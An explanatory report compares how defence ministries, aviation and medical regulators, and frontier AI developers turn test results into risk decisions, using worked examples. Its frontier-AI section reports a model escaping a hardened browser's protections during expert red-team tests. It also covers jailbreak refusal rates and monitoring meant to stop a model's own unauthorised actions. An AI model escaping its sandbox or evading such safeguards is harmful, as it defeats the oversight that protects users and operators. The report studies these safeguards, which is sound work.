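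The only question for B-6 is whether the team has designed such a mechanism, not how well the mechanism works. Project offices use the same questions when they assess low-risk systems, so the supply vehicle's team would also have to answer this one. The team could answer yes because the vehicle has a backup brake, even if smoke often disabled the brake.

A good reviewer would still ask for the failure rate, because the technical review is also supposed to confirm that the team has taken appropriate measures to reduce risk. But the guideline has no scale for severity or likelihood, and no limit to compare the failure rate with. It advises development teams to verify risks "to an acceptable level" before handing a system to military units, without specifying who decides what is acceptable.

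The guideline's appendix, which suggests tools from the US Responsible AI Toolkit, has the same imbalance. For reliability, it lists nine things to measure, including accuracy, uncertainty, processing speed and how well the training data represents the operating environment, and suggests software for detecting drift and simulating attacks. For safety, it suggests one software library that detects unusual data. This could help the supply vehicle notice smoke and stop, but it wouldn't help engineers discover that the load slides off when the vehicle brakes on a slope.

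The text does not say that failing the technical review cancels a project. Reviewers can presumably delay a design or a trial until the team corrects the problem, since the reviews come before both. The ministry left the detailed procedures for a separate document.

### Who reviews the reviewers' own ministry?

The Japan Times reported in July 2025 that objectivity remained a key challenge because ministry officials are responsible for the screening. The ministry that wants a new uncrewed ship therefore also decides whether the ship's AI is good enough. The technical review panel consists of internal staff who know about AI and consult outside experts "as necessary".

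The reviewers are at least separate from the project office, which has to appear before them. NIST's framework similarly accepts internal experts who were not front-line developers. Secrecy also limits how many outsiders can take part. But internal reviewers may find it hard to oppose a project that their superiors support, and the guideline doesn't require them to publish their findings or record why they chose not to consult anyone else.

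The newspaper also points out that the guideline's success depends on how much companies disclose about data they regard as intellectual property. If a company refused to show reviewers its training images, they could still test the finished detector, but they would struggle to find out whether those images included a farmer carrying straw. An outside reviewer would have the same difficulty, so the ministry would need to secure access to the data in its contracts as well as appoint independent reviewers to its panels.

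### Australia names an officer

In 2021, according to *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021), the country had no AI governance framework specifically for its defence organisation. A technical report from its defence scientists offered tools for managing ethical and legal risks. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), which came out in March 2026, now give the department and the armed forces three obligations:

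- They must use AI lawfully.
- They must follow five principles, which call for AI that is accountable, explainable, human-centric, and reliable and secure, and that mitigates bias and unintentional harm.
- They must apply controls in proportion to the likely and potential consequences.

The settings cover every stage from research to decommissioning, so the supply vehicle would fall under them even though it is unarmed. They have no separate principle for safety, so the danger to farmers would come under harm mitigation and also under reliability, which includes provisions for the risk of failure.

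The controls include testing, training, reporting, and reviews after incidents. The settings have no scoring scale and don't define how much control is proportionate. One team might decide that 200 trials of the detector are enough for a fenced track, while another might want 4,000. UK policy leaves a similar judgement to risk owners.

Australia is more specific about who is accountable for the result. Each AI capability has an Accountable Officer, who must document and accept its risks, limitations and controls. The role passes to another person as the capability moves through its life cycle, for example when a vehicle goes from acquisition into service. Officers can delegate authority but remain accountable.

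Suppose the officer in charge of acquisition accepts the supply vehicle's risk of 0.0008 expected deaths, a figure that depends on the fence. Before handing over, that officer must tell the next officer about the risk and the controls. If the new officer wants to take down the fence a year later to make room for harvest machinery, the record should make clear that the accepted figure would no longer apply.

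Who accepts a risk therefore depends on the stage of the system's life, whereas in the US procedure it depends on the level of risk. This makes the responsible person easy to identify, but the settings do not require more serious risks to be accepted by more senior officers. Other Australian defence rules may add that requirement. Without it, an officer under pressure to deliver vehicles could accept a high risk that someone further from the project would refuse.

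Australia must also review whether new weapons are lawful, under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Staff who study, develop or buy a weapon that uses AI must therefore seek legal advice as early as possible on whether and when it needs a review. As in Japan, this legal review would not determine how often an ordinary vehicle might run someone over.

### What India has made public

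India's armed forces launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework in October 2024. According to IndiaAI, a government website, the framework's five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework contains criteria for evaluating AI against these principles, and accompanying guidelines give developers measures for meeting the criteria.

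India separates safety from reliability, as Japan does, but groups safety with security. The shared heading could encourage assessors to consider how an attack might injure someone, which is easier to overlook under the European distinction between safety and survivability. It could also let a team cover security measures such as encryption at length and safety features such as brakes only briefly. The published descriptions omit the criteria, so it is unclear which is more likely.

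An official at the launch called ETAI a "risk-based assessment framework". The announcement does not explain how assessors rate a risk, what score a system needs, who accepts the remaining risk, or whether a bad result can stop a project. The full framework does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether "risk-based" means using a matrix of severity and likelihood or just paying more attention to important systems.

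In *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Gowri (2025), a researcher at an Indian defence think tank, describes ETAI's criteria as structured and says they apply throughout development, but does not list them either. Gowri argues that India's governance of military AI lacks explicit, enforceable rules and relies on organisations' internal practices, with no statutory penalty for organisations that ignore the guidance. If so, even detailed safety criteria might not keep a dangerous system out of service.

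### The five schemes compared

This table covers only what the published documents contain. National safety rules may add other reviews and other grounds for stopping a project.

| Scheme | What triggers a review | What assessors score or judge | How it treats safety | What can stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Defence Agency white paper | A planned purchase, before the critical design review | Metrics for 31 of 45 properties; the list of risks has no ratings | As a result of several properties, followed by separate risk management | Nothing binding, though a buyer could refuse the residual risk |
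| NATO's principles and planned standard | Periodic self-assessment of NATO's own projects | Adherence to six principles; the certification criteria are not public | No principle of its own, but test sites should check for safe use | Nothing public so far, and member countries need not take part |
| Japan's guideline | AI output that affects a destructive function; other projects assess themselves | Legal and policy criteria, then 17 technical questions without a numerical scale | A separate requirement with one question | Failure in the legal and policy review |
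| Australia's policy settings | Any defence use of AI, with legal advice for weapons | Lawfulness, five principles and risks, without a published scale | Within reliability and harm mitigation | Unlawful use, or presumably an Accountable Officer's refusal to accept the risk |
| India's ETAI framework | Not public | Criteria under five principles; the details are not public | A principle shared with security | Not public |

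## How do aviation and medicine separate performance from safety risk?

Civil regulators can refuse to let an aircraft fly or a medical device go on sale, so companies in both industries have to show their evidence to someone outside the company. Most of the defence schemes above have no such check. Aviation and medicine also have written rules on how to use measurements in decisions about risk.

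### How an airline manages safety

International rules require airlines, many manufacturers and other aviation organisations to run a safety management system, which is a set of policies, roles and procedures for controlling danger. Two of its four components are safety policy, which includes naming the responsible managers, and safety promotion, which includes training. The other two separate risk from measurement:

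- In safety risk management, staff look for hazards, assess the risks and design controls.
- In safety assurance, staff monitor and measure daily operations to find out whether those controls work.

Under the US version of these rules, Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, a company must evaluate whether a risk will be acceptable with a control in place before introducing it. The company must also specify which levels of management can accept risks. If monitoring later reveals a new hazard or an ineffective control, the company must go back to safety risk management.

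Suppose an airline installs a landing aid. A camera films the ground ahead, and software trained on images of airports marks the runway on the pilot's display. The airline's analysts realise that snow could make the software mark a parallel taxiway instead. They expect this on 5 of every 10,000 approaches, so they tell pilots to compare the display with satellite navigation and assume they will do so 99% of the time.

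Expected uncaught errors per 10,000 approaches = 5 × 0.01 = 0.05

After a year, flight records show that the aid marked a taxiway only 3 times per 10,000 approaches, but pilots made the comparison just 70% of the time.

Actual uncaught errors per 10,000 approaches = 3 × 0.3 = 0.9

The software performed better than expected, but the rate of uncaught errors was 18 times higher than the rate the managers had accepted. An airline that tracked only the software's accuracy would have missed this. The staff who monitor operations would pass the finding back to the analysts, who might automate the comparison.

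### EASA's four building blocks

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has applied this approach to machine learning in a concept paper, whose second issue came out in March 2024. The paper offers guidance to companies seeking approval but does not guarantee approval. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which can act automatically while a person keeps full oversight and can override them. EASA divides the work into four building blocks.

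| Building block | What the company must do | For the landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness analysis | Describe the system and its users, then assess safety, security and ethics | Work out what could happen if the aid marks a taxiway |
| AI assurance | Show that the data and training produced a model that works across its operating conditions; make the model explainable to developers and investigators; record data in use | Test it on snow-covered runways and keep the images from each approach |
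| Human factors for AI | Give users suitable explanations at the right time, and design for human error | Show the pilot when the aid is unsure |
| AI safety risk mitigation | Decide whether gaps in the evidence leave a risk that needs another layer of protection | Blank the display if satellite navigation disagrees |

A company produces most of its AI assurance evidence during development, while an airline carries out safety assurance during operation. EASA connects the two by asking companies to use the recorded data for a continuous safety assessment. It asks them to look for trends that might be eroding the safety margin, resolve the problems they find and refine their list of risks.

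Human factors have their own block because a person can be a weak safeguard. In a paper for aviation regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions, a test the airline's 99% assumption would have failed.

### Why the safety assessment comes first

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) describes the trustworthiness analysis as a gate to the other three blocks. Every application needs the full analysis, but the depth of the other blocks can vary with how critical the system is and how much authority it has. As in UK defence, the company therefore has to assess the risk before it knows how much evidence it needs.

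Aviation engineers assign software a development assurance level based on how severe the effects of its failure could be. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for failures that have no effect on safety. If pilots use a runway-marking landing aid only in clear weather, when they can see the runway for themselves, a wrong marking might count as major and put the software at level C. If they rely on it alone in fog, the same mistake could cause a collision, which would put the software at level A.

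For now, EASA will not accept supervised machine learning, which learns from labelled examples, at level A or B in airborne equipment, because it has little experience of such systems in operation and lacks accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. The fog aid therefore could not apply for approval, although the clear-weather aid could with identical software and test scores. For unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, EASA will initially accept only level D.

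The safety assessment continues after the company has set the level. Engineers also have to assess any backup they add, and experience in service can change the assessment again.

### What testing can't show

Testing alone would take too long to show that a system meets the strictest safety limits. Aviation authorities generally want major failures to happen less than once in 100,000 flight hours, and hazardous failures less than once in 10 million. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets the first limit, a company would need about 300,000 flight hours without a failure, or 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours. The second limit would require 30 million hours.

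*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, argues that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour across every possible input. EASA also wants limits on how much worse the model could perform on new data, and evidence that it stays stable in unusual cases. Mathematical proof can help with some of this. The same paper describes researchers using a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. But someone has to write down the property to be proved first, which is easier for "turn away from the other aircraft" than for "recognise a runway".

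EASA also expects companies to look for gaps in the operational design domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one suggested method: divide the operating conditions into small boxes, and check how much data each box contains and how stable the model is there. For the landing aid, splitting six conditions, such as height, distance, light and snow cover, into ten bands each would make a million boxes. Many would be nearly empty, and the company would have to collect more data or rule out flying in those conditions.

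### Risk that assurance can't remove

EASA created the fourth block because companies may not be able to open the AI "black box" enough to meet every explainability and learning objective. The unmet objectives leave a risk that nobody can fully measure. EASA suggests monitoring the AI's output and switching to a conventional backup when something looks wrong, or letting the user turn the AI off.

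Suppose each of the airline's flights lasts three hours, so the aid marks the wrong strip once in 10,000 flight hours. That rate is ten times the limit for a major failure. The engineers add an automatic monitor that compares the marked strip with the aircraft's satellite position and an airport map, and blanks the display if they don't match. The monitor misses 1% of the errors.

Undetected errors per flight hour = 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

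This is a tenth of the limit. But if the AI used the same airport map as the monitor to choose between strips, an outdated map could cause errors in both. If the monitor missed a fifth of the AI's errors for that reason, the rate would be 0.00002, twice the limit. EASA therefore includes the mitigation in the safety assessment, where engineers may have to show that it is sufficiently independent of the AI.

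Under this block, EASA lets extra protection make up for incomplete evidence about explainability or learning, but not for an incomplete assessment of safety, security or ethics. This limit is sensible because engineers who haven't identified the taxiway hazard don't know what the monitor should detect.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule than EASA's. Quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants humans to remain the sole decision-making authority. Its rule would exclude many neural networks, however good the monitor was. EASA's approach would admit some of them, but safety would then depend on engineers having anticipated the errors the monitor must catch.

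### The 2025 rule proposal

In November 2025, EASA proposed turning much of this guidance into rules. The proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety.

Under the proposal, an organisation would still need a comprehensive risk assessment before requesting authorisation, the regulatory team at CAE, a training company, explains in Halldale's article. The assessment would cover traditional failures and hazards specific to AI. EASA adds that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations in service. Systems could not continue learning during operation in certified environments, so each new version would go through a controlled change process.

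120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone regulation site, describes the proposed risk assessment in more detail. Assessors would classify hazards from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no impact) and estimate their likelihood per operating hour. The result would determine an assurance level from AL2 to AL6. For now, the rules would exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If that summary is complete, the exclusion is narrower than the concept paper's, which also covered airborne systems whose failure would be hazardous.

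The proposal is only half of the planned rules. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA says this second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. EASA's list of recent AI work for a September 2026 conference did not include it, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that month that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific domains. A joint European and American industry standard was also still a "Draft" in early October, with a target publication date of 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

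### The third concept paper

EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. It also covers Level 3 systems, whose human users may be remote or absent.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of that issue, reports that EASA keeps the four blocks but calls the third "human-centred design", and that the fourth now deals with the dangers of automation that runs with little or no direct human oversight. That would be a change of emphasis from the second issue, which justified the fourth block mainly by incomplete evidence about the model. The two reasons are related because an absent pilot can't notice a mistake that the tests missed.

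The essay also describes a proposal called net safety benefit, under which EASA could reduce an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and a dedicated EASA board would judge each case. The second issue allowed no such reduction for AI.

There is a good argument for this. A landing aid that prevents ten accidents and causes one would save lives, and demanding too much evidence could keep it off aircraft for years. But the company would need good evidence that the aid prevents ten accidents before it could justify providing less evidence about the one it might cause. Early in a system's life, the company may not have good evidence about either. According to the essay, EASA also allows "shadow operations", which let companies gather data from real flights. For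 example, the landing aid could run during approaches without showing the pilot anything.

### How ISO 14971 works

Medical device makers use ISO 14971, an international standard whose current edition dates from 2019. It defines risk much as the US military standard does and covers the device's whole life.

A hypothetical hospital uses software to examine head scans. When the software detects bleeding in the brain, it moves the scan to the front of the queue for a radiologist to interpret.

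| Step in ISO 14971 | What the manufacturer does | For the scan software |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Sets criteria for acceptable risk | Sets a limit on serious harm from missed bleeds |
| Risk analysis | Considers intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards and estimates risks | Estimates how often a missed patient would wait too long |
| Risk evaluation | Compares each risk with the criteria | Finds that the risk is over the limit |
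| Risk control | Reduces the risk, then checks that each measure is in place and works | Retrains the software and tests it again |
| Overall residual risk | Weighs everything that remains against the medical benefits | Compares the remaining delays with the time saved for other patients |
| Production and use | Collects information and reopens the analysis if necessary | Reviews bleeds that hospitals found late |

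The standard ranks controls in much the same order as US defence, from safer design down to safety information and training. The manufacturer also has to consider whether a control creates new risks. For example, making the scan software more sensitive could cause extra false alarms that push other patients down the queue.

ISO 14971 sets no acceptable level of risk, so manufacturers choose their own criteria under a policy that their top management must define. If a risk still exceeds those criteria and the manufacturer can't practicably reduce it further, it can consider whether the medical benefits outweigh the risk.

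An annex to the standard suggests splitting the probability of harm into the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, such as a patient with a bleed waiting in the ordinary queue, and the probability that this situation leads to harm. The software's test results help to estimate the first probability. Estimating the second takes medical knowledge and facts about the hospital, such as how long the queue is at night.

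### What AAMI 34971 adds

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, published AAMI 34971 in 2023 to help manufacturers apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. It leaves the process unchanged and adds questions and examples for each step. Among the problems it describes are:

- training data that is incomplete, inconsistent or wrongly labelled
- bias, for instance because some kinds of patient rarely appear in the data
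- a model that fits its training data too closely and does badly on new patients
- users who trust the software too much
- systems that change as they learn.

An analyst using AAMI 34971 has to work out how each of these problems could harm a patient, whereas a data scientist might treat them as reasons for a disappointing score. For example, if the training data contained few scans from children, the software might miss a child's bleed, the radiologist might read the scan two hours late, and the child might suffer brain damage that prompt surgery would have prevented. The guidance doesn't provide the probability of any of those events, so the manufacturer has to find evidence for each one.

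### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. In January 2025 it published nonbinding draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what to include in an application for a device that uses AI.

The FDA puts risk assessment and performance validation in separate sections. For risk assessment, companies provide a risk management file, and the FDA refers them to ISO 14971 and an earlier version of the AAMI guidance. It emphasizes risks from missing or unclear information. For example, a radiologist might wrongly assume that the scan software also looks for tumours, and delay reading a scan it hadn't flagged.

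To validate performance, companies test the finished device on data independent of the training data. They report how precise the results are and how they vary across sites, equipment and relevant patient groups. Depending on the device, they may also need to test how well doctors perform when using it. The FDA warns that AI developers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model during development, whereas in device regulation it means showing that the device meets users' needs and its intended use.

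The separation makes it harder for a company to present a good test score as its whole safety case. But as with the target-recognition aid, the risk file and the tests could each be sound and still cover different groups of patients.

The FDA handles later updates differently from EASA's concept paper. In final guidance from December 2024, it explained how a company can seek advance authorisation for specified changes to a device's AI. The company must submit a plan that describes the changes, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the plan is authorised, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. For example, a maker of scan software could use such a plan to retrain on images from a new scanner, provided the new version passed the agreed tests.

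### Missing the patients who can't wait

In this fictional example, a group of hospitals scans 1,000 patients with brain bleeds each year. In 900 of them, the bleeding is slow, and leaving the scan in the ordinary queue seriously harms 0.5% of them. The other 100 have fast bleeds at the back of the brain, where there is little room for swelling, and the same delay seriously harms 30%. Patients whose scans go to the front of the queue suffer no harm from delay.

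Three companies offer software. Sensitivity is the share of all bleeds that the software detects.

| Software | Slow bleeds missed | Fast bleeds missed | Sensitivity | Patients seriously harmed by delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 900 | 5 of 100 | 95% | 1.7 |
| B | 10 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 95% | 12.1 |
| C | 68 of 900 | 2 of 100 | 93% | 0.9 |

For software B, the calculation is:

Patients harmed = (10 × 0.005) + (40 × 0.3) = 12.05

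A and B have the same sensitivity, but B leaves seven times as many patients with serious harm. C has the lowest sensitivity and causes the least harm. Training B to catch every slow bleed would raise its sensitivity to 96% but still leave 12 people harmed.

Software could plausibly fail this way because thick bone at the base of the skull often causes streaks on scans of that area. Developers could also overlook the problem if their test data included too few fast bleeds. Suppose B's developers tested it on 200 bleeds, of which only four were fast. They would expect about four misses in total and report a sensitivity of 98%. If the test included 20 fast bleeds, in line with the real mix of patients, they would expect B to miss eight of them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that miss rate would run from about 19% to 64%, but even the lower end is nearly four times B's overall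 miss rate of 5%.

Somebody has to think of reporting fast bleeds separately, because results by age, sex and type of scanner could all be near 95% and give no sign that it is needed. The risk analysis should identify this group, since an analyst who asked which patients would be harmed most by waiting would soon think of fast bleeds. The testers could then collect enough of those scans to measure B's performance on them.

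The choice of comparison matters too. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If C were the older product, B would look slightly better on overall sensitivity. A reviewer would need the results for fast bleeds to see that B missed 20 times as many as C.

B could still be better than nothing, because with no software and no other way to identify urgent scans, all 1,000 patients would wait in the ordinary queue and 34.5 would suffer serious harm. But suppose that the staff who take the scans used to phone a doctor when they saw something alarming, and caught 80 of the 100 fast bleeds that way. Only 20 fast bleeds and the 900 slow ones then had to wait:

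Patients harmed before the software = (900 × 0.005) + (20 × 0.3) = 10.5

If the staff stop phoning because they trust B, the figure rises to about 12, so software with 95% sensitivity has made the hospitals slightly more dangerous. If they keep phoning and catch half of the fast bleeds that B misses, the figure falls to about 6.

Training staff to keep phoning would be cheap, but ISO 14971 ranks training last among risk controls. As a stronger control, the software could send any scan with streaks at the base of the skull straight to a radiologist. This might barely change B's overall sensitivity, so the manufacturer would have to verify the control by counting the patients with fast bleeds who were still waiting.

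## How do frontier AI developers turn test results into risk decisions?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Unlike the maker of the brain-scan software, they don't know what their product will be used for or whom it could harm, because people use the same model to plan holidays, write contracts and look for flaws in software. Most of these companies therefore test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended computer system. If it can, they have to add safeguards before they release it, and sometimes before they continue developing it. They set out these rules in documents called frontier safety frameworks, which became common after a government summit in Seoul in 2024.

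### From a hacking test to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, recommends safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's top management approves or rejects the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

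GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company used test results to reach a decision.

| Step | What happened with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Capability test | OpenAI ran hacking benchmarks, and experts directed the model against a hardened browser and operating system |
| Threshold | Critical: the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
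| Safeguards | Training to refuse harmful requests, filters against misuse, and monitoring that can stop the model's own unauthorised actions |
| Decision | Release, with advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a small group of testers |

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The score could not show that Astra had reached the threshold, because the threshold's first condition concerns *unknown* flaws. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led tests, it escaped the hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

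In early August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical capabilities and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI thus counted missing evidence against the system, as the US military does when it assigns a default rating to unfinished software safety work.

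OpenAI also tested its safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. It found that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. In its announcement, it did not estimate the probability of that harm or state what refusal rate would have been too low.

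A 91.5% refusal rate is hard to interpret on its own. If an attacker made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker would also have to get past the filters and account monitoring. Assessing the risk would require estimates of how well those other layers work, how many attackers would try, and how much damage one successful answer could do.

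### A budget for risk

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose a way to make these estimates. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity over a period of time. It then builds a risk model, which describes step by step how a capability could lead to harm and gives each step a probability. From this model, the developer derives thresholds for two kinds of measurement:

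- A key risk indicator stands in for the danger. It could be a score on a hacking benchmark.
- A key control indicator stands in for the strength of the safeguards. It could be the number of successful jailbreaks per month.

When a model's test results cross a set threshold, its developer must meet a matching threshold for safeguards. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, might need "security level 3" protection against theft to keep the chance of it causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

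They don't show the calculation behind the example, but it could work as follows (the probabilities are invented). Suppose a criminal group has a 10% chance of stealing the model each year under ordinary security and, if it succeeds, a 20% chance of causing $500 million in damage.

Annual risk with ordinary security = 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%

That is twice the tolerance. If security level 3 cuts the chance of theft to 3%, the risk falls within it:

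Annual risk with security level 3 = 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.006, or 0.6%

The company's next model scores 80% on Cybench, and experts now think that thieves would have a 40% chance of causing the damage. If security stays the same, the risk rises to 1.2%. The company must bring the chance of theft below 2.5%, and if it cannot, Campos and colleagues say it must pause development. A company can thus use its risk tolerance and its model's capability to calculate how good its controls must be.

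Customers could also misuse the first model without stealing it. If that adds another 0.5%, the total is 1.1%, which exceeds the limit even though theft alone did not. Under the approach Campos and colleagues describe, a developer divides the tolerance among different risks, so it could not allow the full 1% for theft and another 1% for misuse.

The 20% is the least certain number here, and no benchmark can measure it. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. They acknowledge that linking capabilities to risks numerically is still hard. If the experts' estimates for our thieves ranged from 5% to 50%, the annual risk at security level 3 would range from 0.15% to 1.5%, and the company would not know whether the risk exceeded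 its limit. An outsider could at least see from the calculation where the uncertainty came from.

Developers can do most of their risk management work before the final training run, because they can predict roughly how capable a model will be from the computing power and data they plan to use. Starting early also gives them time to build strong security, which takes a long time, and they are under less pressure then than a week before a launch. Campos and colleagues want a named senior manager to own each risk and a separate chief risk officer to challenge that manager. They would prefer regulators to set the risk tolerance, as the US aviation regulator does by limiting catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours.

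### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Few companies' frameworks contain anything like this calculation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on the proposal by Campos and colleagues. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). They weighted the criteria by importance within four dimensions, which counted equally toward the total.

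| Dimension | Median score | Highest score | Best available practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion. OpenAI came second overall with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

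Risk identification has the lowest median, mainly because companies focus on a few familiar dangers and hardly any commit to searching for new ones. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how a company sets its risk tolerance and connects test scores to safeguards. It has the lowest ceiling, so copying competitors would help least there. No company stated its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. xAI named a severity, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but did not give an acceptable probability. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

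The frameworks also leave companies a lot of room to change their minds. Under many of them, a company "may consider" an important step such as a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both included clauses that let them consider competitors' practices, so either might relax its safeguards if a rival had already released something equally dangerous without similar safeguards. Each such decision could look reasonable by itself, but five releases in a row that each raised the existing risk by 20% would bring it to about two and a half times its original level.

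The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a careless company could outscore a careful one whose document is brief. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The criteria also reflect one organisation's view of good practice. The assessors worked at SaferAI, which also led the proposal by Campos and colleagues and helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. The order at the top also depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Without the governance dimension, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33% to 29%.

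Companies have since revised their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy from May 2025. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that December and a new version of its policy in February 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit Californian and EU rules. OpenAI warns in it that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so readers need to check which one a statement refers to. In August, OpenAI called its safety rules outdated and said it was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the Preparedness Framework's thresholds to classify Astra.

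A revision can also weaken a framework. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

### What an evaluation leaves out

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) states that capability tests show what a model can do but "alone cannot express risk". The tests can also understate what a model can do when testers give it less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than real users will. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change the score.

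Even an accurate test score measures only part of what leads to harm. Suppose a ransomware gang attacks 100 small firms a year and succeeds against two. With a model's help, the gang writes better emails, which raises its success rate from 2% to 3%. It also works faster, so it attacks 300 firms a year and succeeds against nine.

Successful attacks with AI = 300 × 0.03 = 9

A test of the model's emails might predict the rise from 2% to 3%, which by itself would add only one successful attack. The other six come from the extra speed. Ziosi and colleagues describe an emerging method that would include both effects. Analysts choose a representative scenario, divide it into steps, estimate the risk without AI, use test results to estimate how AI changes each step, and combine the estimates. Researchers have applied the method to nine cybersecurity scenarios. The method is harder to use for a disaster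 that has never happened, because there is no record from which to estimate the risk without AI.

Ziosi and colleagues also find no settled way to combine different risks into a single decision. A model might pose an acceptable risk of helping hackers and an unacceptable risk of helping someone make a pathogen, but also offer large benefits for medicine. Many frameworks treat each risk separately and don't explain how the company would weigh the risks and benefits together.

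### What the EU code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers of the most powerful models a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers can choose whether to sign it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it requires them to:

- express each risk estimate in a suitable form, such as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution
- compare the risk with acceptance criteria that include a safety margin
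- involve independent outside assessors under certain conditions
- monitor the model after release
- explain in a report why they decided to go ahead.

The safety margin has to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, for later improvements to the model, and for safeguards that fail. In the theft example, the estimated risk of 0.6% was below the 1% limit. If the company's margin had required estimates below half the limit, the model would have failed.

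The code therefore requires a risk estimate as well as a test score, which is more than most of the 12 frameworks offered. But the estimate can be a word such as "moderate", which a company could write without working through any of the steps above.

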